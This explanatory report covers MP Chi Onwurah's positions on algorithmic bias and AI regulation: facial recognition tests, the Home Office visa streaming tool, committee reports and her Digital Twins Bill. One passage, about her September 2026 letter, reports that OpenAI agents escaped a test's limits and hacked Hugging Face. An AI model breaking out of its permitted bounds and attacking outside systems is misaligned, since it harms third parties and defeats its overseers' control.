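
The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm that police can use at settings with no significant differences between groups. It was due to start operational testing in early 2026.

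### Do algorithms work best on their makers' compatriots?

The American standards agency NIST came closer to comparing makers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), published a month before Onwurah questioned Malthouse, reported tests of 189 algorithms from 99 developers on more than 18 million photos. Rates of false matches often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. In tests that compared one photo with another, the rates were generally highest for West African, East African and East Asian faces and lowest for Eastern European ones. But several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces, sometimes lower than for white faces.

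Onwurah would predict this result, but it doesn't show whether the engineers or the training data were responsible. A Chinese company is likely to have both Chinese engineers and many Chinese faces in its training data, so comparing it with an American company changes both at once. To separate them, researchers would need Chinese and American teams each to train one algorithm on Chinese photos and another on American photos. Grother and colleagues did not try to establish causes, and treated a developer's location as a proxy for the racial mix of its data. In NIST's summary of the study, Grother called the results "an encouraging sign" that more diverse training data might produce fairer outcomes. Cowgill's experiment, which did separate engineers from data, makes it more likely that the data were responsible, though predicting maths scores is a very different task.

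The comparison also shows that developers can avoid large differences between groups. NIST could detect no difference in false matches between groups for some developers' database-search algorithms, and the fairest algorithms were also among the most accurate. One of these developers was Idemia, whose software the Home Office has chosen for a new national face-matching service. NIST did not report who worked on these algorithms, so its results don't rule out the possibility that diverse teams helped.

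### Where in development do harms arise?

Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024) looked beyond face recognition in *AI for All*, a CSIRO review that appeared in a journal in 2025. They went through public databases of reported AI failures and judged that 189 of 551 incidents in one and 144 of 310 in another involved diversity or inclusion. Race was the most common issue in both, followed by gender in one and age in the other.

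Writing about the review in 2026, Bano and Zowghi attributed the harms to unrepresentative training data and to neglect of diversity and inclusion during design, development and deployment. This fits the police case, where the software's version and threshold mattered as well as its design. But the review sorted incidents by the groups involved, not by cause, and left a thorough causal analysis for later work. It therefore cannot show what share of the harms arose at each stage, or how many a more diverse team would have prevented.

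The counts are also uncertain. When a second researcher independently classified the first 100 incidents, the two disagreed on 26 before settling their differences. The databases also omit unreported failures, which may include many of the small exclusions, like a missing period tracker, that Onwurah expects a more varied team to notice.

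## What does she want governments to require of those who build and use algorithms?

Onwurah's 2019 speech on the Home Office's visa algorithm, which supplied her reasoning about engineers, was mainly a demand for regulation.

### Red, amber and green

On 9 June 2019 the Financial Times revealed that the Home Office was using an algorithm to grade visa applicants by risk. Ten days later Onwurah, who then chaired a parliamentary group on Africa that was investigating visa refusals, raised the matter in the Commons. The department would not explain how its "streaming tool" worked. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports that more details emerged the next year, when campaigners took the department to court.

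The tool graded each application red, amber or green. Officials were supposed to examine red applications more closely, and anyone who approved one had to justify it to a more senior officer. The Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities, and anyone with a nationality on the list automatically got a red grade. For other applicants, nationality could be one of several factors that contributed to a red or amber grade, but the department did not reveal how much each factor counted.

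A nationality could be added to the list if it was linked to many "adverse events", such as people overstaying their visas. A refused visa also counted as an adverse event, which created a loop that can occur without machine learning. As an invented example, suppose that applicants from two countries are equally good, but officials refuse 10 per cent of those from the unlisted country and 20 per cent of those from the listed one because they look harder for faults in the listed country's applications. The listed country's refusal rate is then twice as high, which helps keep it on the list.

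Onwurah knew little of this in 2019, but she anticipated much of it. The transcript published by Parallel Parliament (2019) records four objections:

- The secrecy would be worrying in any department and was unacceptable in the Home Office.
- The department denied using race, but its guidance let officials consider nationality and the compliance record of other people from the same region, which can be proxies for race.
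- Officials would be prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, so human checks would tend to confirm the grade.
- The Home Office was using the tool to save money, not to make better decisions.

The last two objections reinforce each other. Officers had targets of up to 60 decisions a day, or one every eight minutes in an eight-hour day, which left them little chance to question a grade.

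UK Human Rights Blog reports that about 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, against 48.59 per cent of red ones. This is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than it looks, because a tool that correctly picked out weak applications would also produce a gap. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to show officers the same applications with different grades.

### Eleven questions for the minister

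Onwurah ended with 11 questions, by her own count. Caroline Nokes, the immigration minister, replied in a speech that UKPOL published as *Caroline Nokes* (2019).

| Subject | What Onwurah asked | What Nokes said |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Does it use machine learning or AI? Is it diverse by design? Does it choose which data to consider? What other algorithms are planned? | It is an "automated flowchart" of yes/no questions, without machine learning. It draws on data about past immigration abuses, travel and sponsors. |
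| Who made it | Did the Home Office, the Government Digital Service or a company create it? Whom did ministers consult? | UK Visas and Immigration had developed it since 2015. |
| Applicants' rights | What rights do applicants have, and do they know about the tool? How long does the department keep their data, and how securely? | No answer |
| Redress | What can applicants do about errors or bias? Does the government's proposed duty of care for online harms apply? | No answer |
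| Regulation | Why did journalists find this before regulators did, and which regulator is responsible? | Regulation was a matter for the Cabinet Office and the digital department. |

Nokes mainly argued that the tool only allocated applications to staff and never decided them. Onwurah had already called this argument the most ridiculous justification ever offered for algorithmic decision-making. Nokes also said that officials did not discriminate by "age, gender, religion or race", a list that omits nationality.

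Her figures are consistent with Onwurah's complaint that African applicants fared worse. The Home Office granted just under 2.9 million of 3.2 million applications in 2018, so roughly 9 per cent failed. In the Africa region, about 25 per cent of non-settlement visa applications failed. The comparison is rough, and it does not show how much of the gap the tool caused.

Nokes conceded most on the make-up of the technology workforce. She regretted the "painfully high prevalence of young white men in the sector" and agreed that bias can exist when a narrow group designs algorithms.

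### The tool's withdrawal

*Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) reports that in June 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a legal campaign group, asked the High Court to find the Home Office's visa algorithm unlawful. They argued that it discriminated by nationality, which the Equality Act protects, so they did not need to show that nationality was a proxy for anything else. A ministerial authorisation allowed closer scrutiny of some nationalities, but the claimants said that the algorithm's grades were also influencing decisions. They also called it irrational that the algorithm treated people as risky partly because it had done so before.

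The Home Office denied that the tool was discriminatory but stopped using it on 7 August 2020, before the court could hear the case. It said nationality would play no part while it redesigned the process. It also promised to assess any new system's effects on equality and data protection, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm* describes the outcome as the first successful judicial review of a British government algorithm, but the case set no precedent because no judge ruled on it.

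The case supports Onwurah's demand for openness much better than it supports her views about engineers. The known faults were a list of nationalities, which the department kept under a minister's authorisation, and the secrecy that prevented applicants from challenging it. Public accounts do not identify who wrote the tool. A more varied team might have objected to the list, but would have needed the department's agreement to remove it.

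### From a digital Bill of Rights to a right to reset

Onwurah's first remedy was a "digital Bill of Rights", which she said a Labour government would introduce. She proposed it in the debate and again in an article, *We must end the use of biased algorithms to process visa applications*. It would give people ownership and control of their data, a right to fair and equal treatment by algorithms, and ways to hold companies and government to account.

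She did not define fair and equal treatment. It could mean that a system ignores nationality, makes mistakes equally often for each group, or approves the same share of applicants from each. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Visa rules also treat nationalities differently on purpose, so the right would need exceptions.

Labour lost the election that December. When it returned to power, it introduced a narrower data bill. Onwurah asked whether the bill was the government's "last word on data" or its first, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill*.

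By then she was chairing the science committee, and its first inquiry under her was about social media. After the murder of three girls in Southport in July 2024, false claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker spread online, and riots followed. In *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the committee concluded that recommendation algorithms had amplified misleading and hateful posts. These algorithms choose what to show people by predicting what will hold their attention. The committee found little evidence that the Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, would have helped even if it had been fully in force.

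The committee set out five principles: public safety, free expression, responsibility, control and transparency. On control, it said users should have a right to reset the data behind the recommendations they see. On transparency, it wanted companies to make their recommendation algorithms and generative AI explainable to public authorities and independent researchers. It also asked for visible labels on all AI-generated content, and for platforms to assess the risks of legal but harmful content.

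The proposals were the committee's as well as Onwurah's. Its 11 members came from three parties and included Kit Malthouse, who had defended police facial recognition against her when he was a minister.

A right to reset would help someone whose feed had become distressing, but only if they knew about it and used it, and the platform would then start learning again with the same aim of holding their attention. It would not stop a system from treating a whole group unfairly. The transparency rule is closer to what Onwurah wanted from the Home Office, but it may be harder to meet, because a company can hand over a modern AI model without being able to explain a particular output.

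The Free Speech Union, which campaigns against restrictions on speech, told the inquiry that its questions assumed far more harm from misinformation and algorithms than the evidence showed. The committee partly conceded this when it called for more research into how far recommendation algorithms spread harm.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's response in October 2025. According to Wiggin's *Social Media, Misinformation and Harmful Algorithms*, ministers saw no need for more legislation on generative AI and pointed instead to the work of Ofcom and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) reports that MPs renewed their calls in 2026 and the government again resisted them.

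### Permission to model a person

With no right to reset in prospect, Onwurah introduced her own bill, the Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill, on 9 September 2026. It concerns the models of individual people that platforms and chatbots build from data such as their friends, purchases and likes. In a press release on her website, she said that companies use these "digital twins" to predict behaviour and target advertising, and in some cases to groom people towards extreme behaviour. A reset would let people delete such data afterwards, whereas the bill would make platforms get express permission first. Under current data protection law, consent is only one of several grounds for using personal data.

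The main difficulty is the bill's breadth. According to the press release, its definition will cover "any algorithms or models which includes people's preferences". The long title in UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) also covers software that models a person's behaviour. That could include a spam filter that learns which messages someone deletes, or a bank's fraud check that learns how a customer usually spends.

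The bill could even cover a use of technology that Onwurah has praised. In a 2025 article for the New Statesman, *Defining our optimal role in the global AI ecosystem*, she described how Sutton Council uses sensors to learn elderly residents' routines, so that it can send help if someone does not get up at the usual time. Asking those residents for permission may be right, but the example shows how far the bill could reach beyond social media.

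Asking for consent could also make systems less fair. If older people refused more often than younger people, companies would have less data about them, and systems trained on the remaining data might serve them worse. If platforms bury the request in a long form, many people will agree without reading it. Parliament could reduce these problems by exempting security uses and setting strict rules on how companies ask for consent.

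The bill is unlikely to become law without government support, according to *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says* (Howse, 2026). It is a Ten Minute Rule Bill, which a backbencher introduces in a short speech, often to draw attention to an issue. Parliament listed its second reading, the first full debate, for 13 November 2026.

The digital Bill of Rights, the committee's recommendations and the Digital Twins Bill all concern accountability, and would apply in the same way to an all-male team and a mixed one. Onwurah's proposals about who builds AI are those of the parliamentary group on diversity in STEM, such as better workforce data and wider reporting of pay gaps, and they set no standard for the software. Making "diverse by design" a legal duty could have connected accountability with who builds the system, but none of these measures does so.

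### Present harms and future ones

Onwurah takes seriously the dangers that more capable AI may bring, which occupy much of the political debate, but she doesn't want them to distract from harms that people already suffer. In November 2024 she welcomed the government's promise to protect the public from future risks, then added that "AI affects all of our lives already" and asked how ministers were gathering evidence on online harms. In Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2024), Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised in reply that departments would publish records of the algorithms they use. This answered her complaint about the visa tool better than her question about online harms.

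In a December 2025 debate on AI safety, which dealt mainly with systems that might kill people or escape human control, Onwurah argued for earlier regulation (Parallel Parliament, 2025). She recalled that while she worked at Ofcom, Britain had held back from regulating the internet in order to support innovation. Large companies had since taken over much of it, she said, and it lacked the variety and safety people might want. The comparison is a fair warning about delay, but it does not prove that early rules would have kept the internet more varied, since large companies can often afford to comply more easily than small ones.

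Onwurah pressed Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, about loss of control over AI in a letter of 4 September 2026. In July, several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In the letter, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether companies had to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

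The letter also concerned Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. He had taken a lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic and intended to keep his post at ARIA. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two organisations. None of the letter's eight questions is about bias or the make-up of AI teams.

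Bias has also become less prominent in the government's own work. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Shockat Adam, an independent MP, complained in the December debate that the change had shifted the institute's focus from problems such as algorithmic bias and discrimination to cybercrime, biological threats and national security. Onwurah asked Narayan about the new name in February 2026, but did not mention bias. Narayan said the name reflected AI's growing importance for national security and had probably helped the institute attract certain kinds of specialist.

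### Existing regulators or a new law

She put that question as a guest of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers. The transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), contains Narayan's fullest case against a single law for AI. He argued that:

- Equality, privacy and data protection law already apply to AI, as they do to any other statistical method.
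- Governments regulate better when they target specific harms, such as those to children online.
- Fixed rules may suit a fast-changing technology badly.
- The AI Security Institute can test models before release, while regulators enforce the law afterwards.

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat on Onwurah's committee, had made a similar point in December. He compared regulating AI to regulating the wheel instead of the car.

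This approach depends on someone checking that the existing laws leave no gaps. Onwurah asked Narayan whether the government had done the gap analysis that her committee's predecessor requested in 2023. He said he had not seen a review covering AI as a whole. His department had found one gap, which left some chatbots outside the Online Safety Act, and was seeking powers to close it. He could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked for others.

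She then asked who was responsible for ethical standards in AI across government. Narayan said each department was responsible for its own and the Government Digital Service worked on common standards, but he did not know what powers it had to enforce them. Almost seven years after Nokes referred her to other departments, Onwurah still could not get a minister to name one body in charge.

Onwurah, a self-described "tech evangelist", shares ministers' enthusiasm for AI and differs from them mainly in wanting enforceable rules alongside rapid adoption. In the New Statesman she urged Britain to go "hard and fast" in adopting AI across the public and private sectors. She also championed open-source AI, whose code or models others can inspect and reuse, partly because it allows scrutiny.

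The human rights committee went further than ministers in its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. It called AI law patchy and confused, and said no single body co-ordinates AI regulation. It recommended an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It also wanted more responsibility to fall on the companies that develop AI, which can now pass liability to the organisations that use it. Onwurah took part in the inquiry's questioning but was not a member of the committee.

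Britain still has no general law on AI. The Equality Act and data protection law cover many of the harms she describes, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets conditions on automated decisions. In late 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Onwurah's committee that she would legislate where needed, but did not commit to an AI Bill.

A new prime minister reorganised the government in July 2026. Narayan now attends Cabinet and works across the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Parliament had set up Onwurah's committee to scrutinise the old science and technology department. By October the committee had returned to an earlier name, the Science and Technology Committee, according to *What should MPs put under the microscope?* (2026), and Onwurah was still its chair.
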